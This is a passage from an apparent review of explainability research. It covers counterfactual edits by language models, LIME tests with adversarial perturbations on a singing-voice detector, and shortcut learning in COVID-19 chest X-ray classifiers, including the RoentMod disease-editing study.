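When asked to make a cheap house expensive, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. This answer always works if the model classifies at least one house as expensive and never lowers its estimate when a house gets bigger. A program that always printed "10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors" would score 100% on every such model without any information about where its decision boundary lies. For example, the same answer would work for a model that switches to "expensive" at 4,000 square feet and for one that switches at 9,000.

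A small edit is much less likely than a large one to change a classifier's prediction by luck, so when it does, it is better evidence of what the classifier relies on. A small change is also more useful to a patient, who might be able to lower their blood pressure by 10 points but not by 60.

Rewording a question moves the boundary a little, but 91.4% of Llama's failed income edits still failed under all 50 wordings that Mayne and colleagues tried. The distance is not too hard to compute either, since o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. The written reasoning of one DeepSeek model offers a better clue to why the models fail. In the 30 examples that the researchers read, the model compared distances correctly but treated the classifier as another system and never considered what it would answer itself. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only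 from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation, which seems plausible, though they did not test it.

### Larger models and better training

Two papers from 2026 are more encouraging. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten Llama and Qwen models for minimal edits to film reviews and sentence pairs. Each doubling in model size raised the share of edits that changed the answer by about 12 percentage points. For film reviews with the plainest prompt, the share was 3% for the smallest Llama model and 94% for the largest Qwen model. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' main results, the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons between two models from the same family and worse in five, although they write that smaller models tended to do better.

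The 94% seems hard to reconcile with the collapse that Mayne and colleagues found when they asked for small edits. The task may explain part of the difference. In a film review, the model can identify the words that express the judgement, and replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes the score a lot. Nothing in a house's description marks the point at which its price passes $1.5 million. That Qwen model's edits were also not very small. Their closeness score of 0.78 means that they changed about a fifth of the review. Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim to have found the smallest edits, and changing a few words might have been enough.

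They also checked the edits against passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. Even for the largest models, only 50% to 59% of the changes fell inside those passages. First asking a model to name the important words raised this overlap in most settings, but it did not reliably make the edits work and often made more of them fail. An edit can therefore look more sensible to a reader while explaining the model less well.

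*Macro* (2026) tries to fix the trade-off with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse edits. Success rose by 12.55%, while the edits became 3.13% smaller on average. Ordinary training on good examples did worse on both measures. So the trade-off can be avoided, at least on free text, where the comparison is with earlier edits rather than with the smallest edit that works.

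### Showing people the path

Even a correct counterfactual is of little use if people learn nothing from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. One of their five methods, which they call Decision Boundary, shows a path of edits. It adapts an idea from image classifiers, including the work on faces by Joshi and colleagues:

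1. Make many altered copies of the input and keep those that receive the other label.
2. Choose the copy with the fewest changed words.
3. Apply its changes one at a time, always picking the one that moves the classifier's score least.
4. Show the user each step with its score, or only the last four steps if the path is longer.

This order puts the biggest changes last, and the label flips at the final step. As in the review with the dull plot, when the label flips depends partly on the order of the changes.

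The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with short film reviews or with census records that a network used to predict income. In one test, they studied 16 examples, predicted the classifier's labels for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted again. In the other, they saw an input with its predicted label and predicted the classifier's label for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong classifications so that participants couldn't do well by always giving the correct label.

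The edit path did not produce a clear improvement. The first two rows below group the answers by data type, and the last two group the same answers by test type.

| | Change in users' accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 |
| Census records | +5.3 | −4.8 to +15.4 |
| Predicting labels of new inputs | −0.9 | −12.8 to +11.0 |
| Predicting the effect of an edit | +2.5 | −9.1 to +14.1 |

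The intervals are so wide that the path could have helped a lot or done harm. LIME improved predictions on census records by 11.3 points, and a method that shows a similar known example improved predictions about edits by 9.5 points. These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

A path may not help users predict a label because it shows only one place where the label changes, and they may need to know about another. In one failure, the classifier had called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Users had to predict its label for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", which the classifier called negative. The path ended at a different negative sentence, which replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique".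 Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

Users also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons behind the model's prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. The edit path averaged 3.9 on film reviews and 4.6 on census records. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better users' predictions for any of the methods, so a developer can't tell which explanations work by asking people which ones they like.

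## Singing-voice detection: do local explanations name the parts that change the label?

An experimenter can also test an explanation without asking anybody, by changing part of an input so that the label changes and then checking whether the explanation points to that part. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to LIME explanations of a neural network that detects singing in recorded music.

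The network's input is a spectrogram of about 1.6 seconds of audio, which shows time along one axis, frequency along the other and loudness as brightness. The network predicts whether someone is singing in the middle of the excerpt. Praher and colleagues trained it on 61 songs, and it was wrong about 11.5% of the time on 16 test songs.

To apply LIME, they cut each excerpt into 20 rectangular segments, five time slices by four frequency bands. They made 8,192 altered copies of each excerpt by replacing random segments with the spectrogram's average value, then fitted the usual linear model to the network's outputs. A large positive weight means that removing the segment lowers the score for the predicted label.

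### Shapes drawn on the spectrogram

Earlier work had shown that drawing on a spectrogram could make a previous version of the network mislabel it. Praher and colleagues took one excerpt without singing from each test song and drew shapes on it until the label changed to "singing". In the examples they show, LIME's top three segments covered the drawings. LIME's linear model also fitted the network's outputs fairly well.

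The drawings were large and obvious, so a method that finds them might still miss a subtler cause. Many evaluations of explanations nevertheless stop at this point because the highlighted parts look right.

### Adding back part of a perturbation

For a stricter test, Praher and colleagues used adversarial examples with perturbations that a listener would hardly notice. They made some by altering the sound wave and others by altering the spectrogram directly. The search succeeded for 60.5% of excerpts on the sound wave and 28.4% on the spectrogram. From each song they took ten successes in each direction, "no singing" to "singing" and the reverse, and tested them as follows:

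1. Run LIME on the altered excerpt to rank the 20 segments by their contribution to the new, wrong label.
2. Subtract the original spectrogram from the altered one, which leaves the perturbation alone, and cut it into the same 20 segments.
3. Go back to the original excerpt and add the perturbation only in the segments that LIME ranks highest.
4. Check whether the label changes, as it did with the whole perturbation.
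5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the segments in which the perturbation is largest, and compare the two success rates.

The table gives the share of labels that changed. The last two columns use equal numbers of segments for each excerpt.

| Direction and type of attack | LIME's top three segments | All segments with a positive LIME weight | Same number of segments, largest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
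| No singing to singing, sound wave | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| No singing to singing, spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Singing to no singing, sound wave | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Singing to no singing, spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

Choosing segments by size also did better than LIME's ranking for almost every fixed number of segments from 1 to 20. With LIME's ranking, changing close to 100% of the labels took nearly all 20 segments.

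A perturbation spread over the whole spectrogram might be hard for any method to locate, so Praher and colleagues looked for excerpts whose label changed when they added only the one, three or five largest pieces of the perturbation. They then ran LIME again on these partly altered excerpts. When they altered a single segment, LIME ranked it first less than half the time, which may still be well above chance, since a random guess would be right 5% of the time. When they altered three or five, LIME's top segments rarely included all of them.

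The linear model's fit didn't help to tell right explanations from wrong ones. On average, it was only slightly better when LIME had found the altered segment than when it hadn't, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. Praher and colleagues conclude that such explanations cannot reliably find the most relevant parts of an input unless those parts are rather obvious, and that a good fit may give "a false sense of security".

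### Removing a segment and undoing a change

The results show that LIME is poor at locating a small perturbation. It may still describe the network correctly, because it removes whole segments, including both the music and the perturbation, while the test adds small values and leaves the music in place.

Suppose an excerpt has three segments whose contributions to a "singing" score simply add up, and any total above 0 means "singing". A removed segment contributes 0. (The figures are invented.)

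| Segment | Contribution in the original | Added by the perturbation | Fall in the altered excerpt's score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5.0 | +0.2 | 5.2 |
| B | −1.0 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −5.0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| Total | −1.0 | +1.7 | |

The perturbation raises the score from −1.0 to +0.7 and changes the label to "singing". LIME's linear model fits this classifier perfectly and correctly ranks A first, because removing A lowers the score most. But adding only B's part of the perturbation to the original raises the score to +0.5 and changes the label, while adding only A's part raises it to −0.8 and leaves the label the same. LIME would rank A first even if B were the only altered segment. An explanation can therefore describe the effect of removing segments perfectly and still fail both of the stricter tests.

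This also explains why LIME did well on the drawings. A bold shape dominates the segment that contains it, so removing the segment has much the same effect as erasing the shape.

The comparison with the largest pieces is also demanding. The search for a perturbation penalises its size, so the large pieces probably lie where they affect the score most. Praher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody with an ordinary recording could rank segments this way. They don't report how often randomly chosen segments would have changed the label, which would have been a fairer minimum standard.

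Still, the failure matters to anyone who reads LIME's top segments as the reason for a label. Segment A was just as loud when the network gave the right answer, so a developer who inspected it would learn nothing about the error. LIME may also misjudge how much each segment contributes to the label, because segments interact in a real network and LIME's linear model cannot represent that. One could test this by removing LIME's top three segments from the altered excerpt and checking whether the label changes back more often than when three other segments are removed. Praher and colleagues did not report such a test, so their study leaves open how much of the mismatch is LIME's error and how much arises because LIME measures something other than what changed the label.

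### What the altered copies contain

LIME's explanations depend on how the classifier treats inputs with parts missing. Rahnama and Boström measured how much such inputs differ from real ones, for text and photographs. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two samples in the average value of any function from a broad family. It is zero only if both samples come from the same distribution.

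Researchers compared LIME's altered copies of 717 newsgroup posts with the most similar posts in the training data. With 20 copies per post, the copies differed significantly from the real posts in every case. The classifier's outputs on the copies also differed significantly from its outputs on the real posts in 72% of cases with 20 copies, and in nearly all cases with 100. For photographs, the researchers compared the copies with random images of the predicted class, and five copies were enough to show a difference in all 188 cases.

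Unsurprisingly, a text with random words deleted differs from a real one. Rahnama and Boström also write that the discrepancy grows with the number of copies. For photographs it rises from 0.64 with five copies to 65.32 with 500, almost exactly in proportion. The distance between two distributions doesn't depend on the number of examples drawn from them, so the growth probably comes from how they scaled the statistic.

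They then asked whether the shift makes LIME's linear model less faithful to the classifier. If $f$ is the classifier's score for a class and $g$ is the linear model's, they define fidelity as

$$\frac{1}{|f-g|+1}.$$

Fidelity is 1 for a perfect match and 0.8 for a difference of 0.25. If both scores are probabilities, it can't fall below 0.5, so a value near 0.5 is a bad result. Average fidelity was low for text and lower for photographs. Rahnama and Boström call the text result not much better than random. A larger shift went with lower fidelity only "in certain cases". This is weak evidence that the shift causes the poor fit, because they did not reduce the shift to see whether fidelity improved, and a linear model may be too crude for these classifiers.

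In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) examined how classifiers label the material that replaces a removed segment. They took 1,100 clips and replaced each entire spectrogram with silence, with the average level at each frequency, or with noise. One classifier's top label was "silence" for silence, usually "mains hum" for the average levels, and usually "white noise" for noise. Another classified complete silence as "music", though with a confidence of only 0.19. So when LIME replaces a segment, the score can change because the segment is gone or because the classifier responds to the replacement.

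García-Peguinho and colleagues also replaced only parts of each clip and recorded the scores for all 527 classes. Depending on the classifier and the replacement, 41% to 77% of the movement in the scores was at right angles to the straight line between the scores of the fully replaced clip and those of the original, so a single number could not describe the change. LIME cannot detect this movement because it uses the score of only one class. Some of the movement could occur even with a perfectly neutral replacement. If a clip contains a dog and a car, for example, hiding only the car will change the balance between their scores.

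Changing the replacement may not be enough to fix LIME. Praher and colleagues tried three constant values in the singing test and got similar results. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tested LIME on photographs, using a program to fill the gaps with realistic content. Plain LIME's rankings agreed more closely across repeated runs (0.889, where 1 is complete agreement) than those of the two versions with realistic filling (0.852 and 0.723). So the more natural copies did not make the explanations more stable, though agreement between runs does not show whether a ranking is right. Other versions of LIME change how it samples the copies, and *ABLE* (2025) lists several of them.

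### Tests that remove the highest-ranked parts

The usual way to test an explanation, as with the ECG heat maps, is to remove or distort the features it ranks highest and measure how much worse the classifier does. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a version that also removes the lowest-ranked features first, as a control. The degradation score is the average gap between the two sets of results,

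$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(P^{\text{low}}_i - P^{\text{high}}_i\right),$$

where $P^{\text{low}}_i$ and $P^{\text{high}}_i$ are the classifier's confidence after the removal of $i$ features, starting from the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked. Suppose confidence goes 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 in the first order and 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 in the second. The gaps are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is about 0.43.

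This measure has the same weakness as LIME's altered copies, because something has to replace the removed values. Baer and colleagues found that the measure worked well for some classes and poorly for others in the same dataset. They suspect that a replacement value such as zero can resemble one of the classes. Replacing an important stretch with zeros might then make the classifier more confident in that class, and a correct explanation would get a bad score.

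The same group checked the measure against known answers in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random place in artificial noise and trained networks to tell two versions of it apart. Explanations that located the pattern well did not reliably get high degradation scores, and the two measures often disagreed about which class had the better explanations. The known answers are debatable because in half of the datasets the classes differed only in the length of the pattern. The quiet stretch after a short pattern is therefore also evidence for its class, but it counts as irrelevant under the location measure.

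Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, tested four explanation methods on a network that detects faults in recordings of machines. They compared the importance each method gave to five frequency bands with the change in the network's output when they set a band to zero. Occlusion, which blanks out patches of the input and measures the change in output, had an average correlation of 0.88. The other three methods, which use the network's gradients, ranged from 0.40 to 0.54. Buck and colleagues admit that their test favours occlusion because both remove parts of the input. LIME does too, so it would probably have the same advantage.

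### Small edits at the frequencies an explanation names

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, combined removal with small edits, much as the singing study did, but with more success. Their program removes different groups of frequencies from a clip to find a minimal set that is enough to keep the label. It then changes the strength of the most important frequency in that set and extends the edit to more frequencies until the label changes or it has edited 1,000 of them.

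For one music genre classifier, this changed the label of 79% of the clips it originally classified correctly. For 58% of those changed clips, editing only one of about 240,000 frequencies was enough. That is about 46% of all the correctly classified clips, although the abstract gives 58% as the overall rate. The other four genre classifiers needed more edits, or their labels stayed the same more often.

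Changing the strength of a frequency is close to removing part of it, which may be why a ranking based on removal works better here than it did for adversarial noise. But Kelly and Chockler did not compare their choices with equally loud frequencies chosen another way. If almost any loud frequency would have worked, their success would show that the classifiers are fragile, not that the ranking is right. They also argue that removal gives sound a natural neutral value. Later experiments with silence, which Kelly co-authored, contradict this.

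### A cough as a planted shortcut

The most convincing recent test adds a shortcut to the training data so that the experimenter knows what the classifier has learned. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise emotions in speech after adding a cough to every "happy" recording. On test recordings, its AUROC for "happy" was 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a network trained without the coughs. This difference is strong evidence that the first network used the coughs.

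Bolaños and colleagues then explained its predictions with a relative of LIME. Their method replaces short stretches of sound with silence, but fits a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) instead of a linear model, so it can represent interactions between stretches. Its importance scores separated the coughs from the rest of the recording with an AUROC of 0.92. In a published example, the network trained without coughs relied most on the word "great" and only a little on the cough. The explanation therefore changed with the network, which would not have happened if the method had only marked unusual sounds.

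A cough, like a drawn shape, is distinct, and silencing that part of the recording removes it. The result is good evidence that removal-based explanations can find this kind of shortcut, but it doesn't contradict their failure on faint perturbations. The same applies to another test, in which a network had to detect the word "little". Every method located the word almost perfectly, including a plain linear fit similar to LIME's. Bolaños and colleagues used only recordings that the network had classified correctly, since a wrong prediction might depend on something outside the word.

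They also asked whether a removal score could replace the recorded positions of the events, which take a lot of work to collect. On artificial drum sequences, where the network counted bass-drum hits, a SHAP-based method had the best removal score but was the worst of the methods they compared when judged by the actual positions of the hits.

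## COVID-19 X-rays: finding why accuracy fell at other hospitals

Unlike the experimenters who planted the coughs, people who work with hospital data don't know in advance which shortcut to look for. Often their first hint is that a classifier does worse on another hospital's scans, and they then have to work out why.

In 2020, many research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one and found that it lost much of its accuracy on X-rays from other hospitals. To look for the cause, they used saliency maps, a generative model and manual image edits.

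### How the source gave away the label

Many of the published networks were trained on two combined collections, one with the COVID-19 scans and one without any. DeGrave and colleagues built one such dataset (Dataset I) and another that looked safer because all its scans came from one region of Spain (Dataset II).

| | Collection without COVID-19 | Collection with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 scans from one US hospital | 408 scans from journal figures and websites, 312 of them with COVID-19 |
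| Dataset II | 96,270 scans from one hospital in the Valencia region | 1,596 scans from several hospitals in the same region, all with COVID-19 |

A classifier could score perfectly or almost perfectly on either dataset by recognising the source of each scan and ignoring the lungs. In Dataset I, ranking every scan from the journals and websites above every scan from the US hospital gives an AUROC of about 0.9996. In Dataset II, ranking by source gives an AUROC of exactly 1.

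The researchers trained five copies of the network on each dataset, using different random splits, and tested them on new scans from the same sources and on the other dataset.

| Training data | AUROC on new scans from the same sources | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since random guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60% in the second. The second result surprised DeGrave and colleagues, who had expected scans from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

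### Other reasons for the fall

Accuracy can fall at a new hospital even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut. A very flexible network might learn quirks that a simpler one would miss, so the researchers also trained two simpler models, but the accuracy gap between hospitals did not shrink.

The labels might also mean different things in the two datasets. Journals tend to print scans with visible disease, but the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when a patient's lungs look clear. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19. The AUROC on Dataset I of the networks trained on Spanish scans rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, so the difference in labels explains little of their fall in performance there.

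This check does not cover the opposite direction, in which networks trained on Dataset I had to detect infections in Spanish patients. A network cannot detect an infection from lungs that look normal, so part of the fall from 0.992 to 0.76 may have nothing to do with shortcuts.

### From a highlighted region to a cause

A saliency map might highlight a letter in the corner of a scan. The conclusion that this letter explains the fall in accuracy combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

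| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The map highlights the region | Maps of many scans |
| The network depends on the region | A change in the network's score when only that region changes |
| The region caused the fall in accuracy | A smaller fall after retraining without that region |

For their maps, DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients. It gives pixel $i$ of scan $x$ the importance

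$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a random training scan without COVID-19 and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two scans, measures how fast the network's output $f$ changes with pixel $i$, multiplies that rate by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the scans, and averages the results over many blends. The blends look like double exposures, as in mixup boundary analysis, so the maps depend partly on how the network responds to unnatural images.

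The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (the letters that show left or right on an X-ray) and the arrows and other annotations found only in the journal and website scans. They also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19.

To check the maps, the researchers took 100 scans that the network had classified as negative and replaced the most important 10% of pixels with pixels from an average COVID-19 scan. This raised the COVID-19 score more than replacing the same number of random pixels. One sentence in the supplement gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake. The network therefore depends on the highlighted pixels as a group, but these can include lung as well as lettering, so the check can't show that the lettering matters.

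### Turning negative scans into positive ones

The next step was a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that learn to translate between two groups of images. One generator, $G$, makes a negative scan $x$ look like a COVID-19 scan, and the other, $F$, makes a COVID-19 scan $y$ look negative. Like the ECG generator, both train against networks that try to spot generated examples. A penalty on the round trip,

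$$\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1,$$

pushes the generators to preserve enough of the original scan to rebuild it.

Unlike latent shift and progressive exaggeration, a CycleGAN is trained without the classifier. Its edits show differences between the two collections that any network could have learned, but not which of them a particular network learned. The generators made the lungs more opaque to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, which makes medical sense. They also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

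DeGrave and colleagues then ran the classifiers on the edited scans, and the classifiers reliably gave them the new label. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (2021), DeGrave takes this to mean that the audited networks used the features the generators had changed. That is a fair conclusion about the changes as a whole, but the lungs, markers and borders changed together, so a network that used only the lungs could have changed its label too.

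### Swapping the markers by hand

The hand-made edits change one feature at a time. In one test, the researchers swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative scan. In another, they moved the shoulders in a negative scan to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the COVID-19 scans. As a control, they repeated each test with 1,000 random patches of the same size.

They report the network's output as log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of COVID-19.

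| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative scan receives the positive scan's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.498 |
| Positive scan receives the negative scan's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0.99995 | 0.988 |
| Shoulders of a negative scan move to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

The published p-values imply that only four of the 1,000 random patches raised the negative scan's score more than the marker did, and that none lowered the positive scan's score more. For the shoulders, the number was also four. The general disturbance from pasting in a patch would not explain why one marker raised the score and the other lowered it. These results are good evidence that the network depends on the markers.

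None of these edits changed the label at a cutoff of 0.5, although the first moved the scan almost exactly to the decision boundary. The p-values also compare patches within particular scans, so they do not measure how often a marker matters across patients.

### Did the markers cause the fall?

A network can rely on a marker that doesn't affect how it ranks scans at a new hospital. Suppose a network adds 10 points to a scan's score for a marker that, in the training data, appears on every COVID-19 scan and no other. If the new hospital prints that marker on all its scans, every score rises by 10 and the ranking depends only on the lungs. The AUROC falls if the network learned little about lungs. Covering the marker at the new hospital would lower every score by 10 and leave the AUROC unchanged. Testing whether the marker caused the fall would require retraining the network without it.

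The 2020 study did not train a network on images without markers. It supports the third claim by ruling out other explanations and by using average images of the four collections to show that their markers and borders differ systematically. This is good evidence that features of the source together caused much of the fall in accuracy, but it does not establish how much the markers contributed.

An older study of pneumonia, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), gives stronger evidence about the role of the source. A network trained on scans from two hospital systems had an AUROC of 0.931 on new scans from both together, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each separately, where knowing the source doesn't help. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave 0.861. At a third hospital system the network scored 0.815, close to the better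 of its two separate results. Most of the fall from 0.931 therefore seems to have happened because knowing the source no longer helped. This comparison is hardly possible with Dataset I, because the US hospital has no COVID-19 scans.

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, did retrain without the suspect regions, by blanking out everything except the lungs. On scans from the same sources, the best F1 score for COVID-19, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.94 to 0.83. The drop is consistent with losing a shortcut, and their heat maps for full scans often highlighted the upper corners, where annotations usually appear.

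Teixeira and colleagues' lungs-only networks reached an F1 of 0.74 when recognising COVID-19 scans from a different collection. They did not run that test on full scans, so we can't tell whether removing the background reduced the drop in performance.

Removing the background didn't hide the source either. A network trained to identify a scan's source had an F1 of 0.93 on full scans and 0.78 on the lungs alone. Contrast and sharpness may be part of the reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that both depend on the X-ray equipment and settings and can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 data. Because they affect the whole image, a map that highlights regions would not readily reveal them.

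### Shortcuts that work at both hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut may also work at the new hospital, in which case accuracy there does not fall and an outside test does not reveal the problem. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the projection, which is whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. The networks achieved an AUROC of at least 0.949 on these tasks when tested on the other dataset.

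A shortcut can inflate accuracy elsewhere, though, only if it is linked to the disease in the same way there. Men are more common in the COVID-19 collection of both datasets, but the difference is so small that sex alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.54. The link between projection and the disease reverses between the datasets. In Dataset I, front-to-back scans make up 26% of the COVID-19 collection and 40% of the other collection, while in Dataset II they make up 58% and 5%. A classifier that used only the link it learned from Dataset I would have an AUROC of about 0.57 on that dataset and 0.23 on Dataset II. Projection is therefore more likely to explain part of the fall than to have inflated the 0.76.

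That leaves the patient's position, which DeGrave and colleagues say differs in a similar way in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance comes from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the 0.76 comes from position.

### Better data from 25 hospitals

In the Physics World article, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute scans both with and without the disease. The UK's national COVID-19 collection is closer to this ideal because it takes scans from many hospitals. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues used this collection in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) to train ten published network designs on 20,515 scans from 25 hospitals, 8,337 of them positive. They tested the networks on scans from Leeds, which they had excluded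 from training, and on 852 scans from Granada in Spain.

The networks did about as well as radiologists on scans from UK patients but poorly on the Spanish scans. They also did better on men than on women, and routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases that resemble COVID-19.

The poor result in Granada does not by itself show that the networks used a shortcut. The Granada scans all had the same projection, came from one type of scanner and had already been cropped. A scan there counted as positive if the patient tested positive within 24 hours of it, whereas the UK window ran from 14 days before the scan to 28 days after. Of Granada's 426 positive scans, 76 showed no visible sign of the disease. The UK data might also contain a shortcut, because every scan from before 2019 counted as negative, so anything that reveals a scan's age helps to predict its label.

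Harkness and colleagues studied whether networks confuse COVID-19 with other diseases by changing the Leeds test set, without editing the scans. In one version they left out patients with other kinds of pneumonia, and in another they counted every pneumonia as positive. Comparing these versions can show that a network confuses the diseases. But patients with pneumonia also differ from other patients in age and general health, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the pneumonia.

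### Adding one disease to a normal scan

An edit to a single patient's scan avoids that problem. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, introduced a tool that adds a disease to a normal chest X-ray, and used it on classifiers that score many diseases at once. Sick patients often have several diseases together, so a classifier may learn to use one as a shortcut for another. The test works as follows:

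1. Take a real scan on which the radiologist's report mentions no disease.
2. Compress it into a code, add noise, and remove the noise under a written instruction such as "right upper lobe mass".
3. Repeat this for six diseases, which gives seven versions of each patient's scan.
4. Run the classifier on all seven and convert each score to a percentile, its rank among the classifier's scores for the whole collection.
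5. For each added disease, record the median change in the percentile of every disease.

RoentMod combines Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, with RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to X-rays from a Boston hospital. Combining them required no further training.

Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited scans without knowing the instructions and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six diseases in the test, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of the scans. Cooke and colleagues dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70%.

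All four classifiers tested gave higher scores to diseases that the edits were not meant to add. One of them, ELIXR-B, raised its scores for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ reacted least, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 points.

Some of these increases may be correct. When the instruction was to add oedema, the radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the scans, compared with 35% to 50% for the other diseases. A classifier that gives a higher score for an enlarged heart when the scan shows one is not using a shortcut. Cooke and colleagues therefore compare the classifiers' scores with how often the radiologists saw each pair of diseases together.

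Other increases may come from the generator. As with the ECG edits, each edited image is compared with the original rather than with an unedited reconstruction, so any general haze the generator added would count as an effect of the disease. Both ELIXR-B and Ark+ tended to report oedema whichever disease was added, as such a haze might cause. There is some evidence against this explanation, because saliency maps for another classifier highlighted the added disease even when the score was for a different one. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may contain changes too subtle for a human reader to see.

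Percentiles can also make an effect look larger than it is. If 60% of all scans have pneumonia scores between 0.02 and 0.05, a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 counts as 60 percentile points, even though 0.05 is still far below a cutoff of 0.5. The test shows that the classifiers respond to the edits, but not how often the response would change a diagnosis.

### Retraining on edited scans

Cooke and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut. They trained a new classifier on 65,315 real scans from the US hospital in Dataset I and 136,000 synthetic ones, most of which RoentMod had edited to add a single disease. The table compares its AUROC with that of an existing classifier trained only on real scans from that hospital. The outside test uses Dataset II's Spanish collection without COVID-19.

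| Disease | US hospital, real scans only | US hospital, with synthetic scans | Spanish hospital, real scans only | Spanish hospital, with synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
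| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The new classifier also reacted much less to added diseases. This comes closer than the COVID-19 study to testing the third claim, because the researchers weakened the dependence and then measured accuracy at another hospital. Accuracy there rose for five of the six diseases, but the gains were small except for hernia. Ark+, which was trained on far more real scans, still did much better on pneumonia (0.877).

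Even these gains may have another cause. The two classifiers used different training procedures, and the generator had learned from a Boston hospital's data, so the synthetic scans added information from a second hospital. A fairer comparison would train the same network twice, once with scans that each show a single added disease and once with generated scans in which diseases co-occur as often as they do in real patients.

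Retraining also created the opposite error. Because each edit added only one disease, the new classifier tended to score a disease too low when another was present. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several diseases to the same scan, which would matter in practice because hospital patients often have more than one.

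## Tabular data: comparing explanations before and after a shift

DeGrave and colleagues could measure the fall in accuracy between hospitals because they had a diagnosis for every scan. A bank that uses a classifier to approve five-year loans can see this month's applications and the model's predictions, but it won't know for years which applicants repay. It can check whether the new applications differ from the old ones, but many differences don't affect the model, and a simple comparison of the data won't show which ones do.

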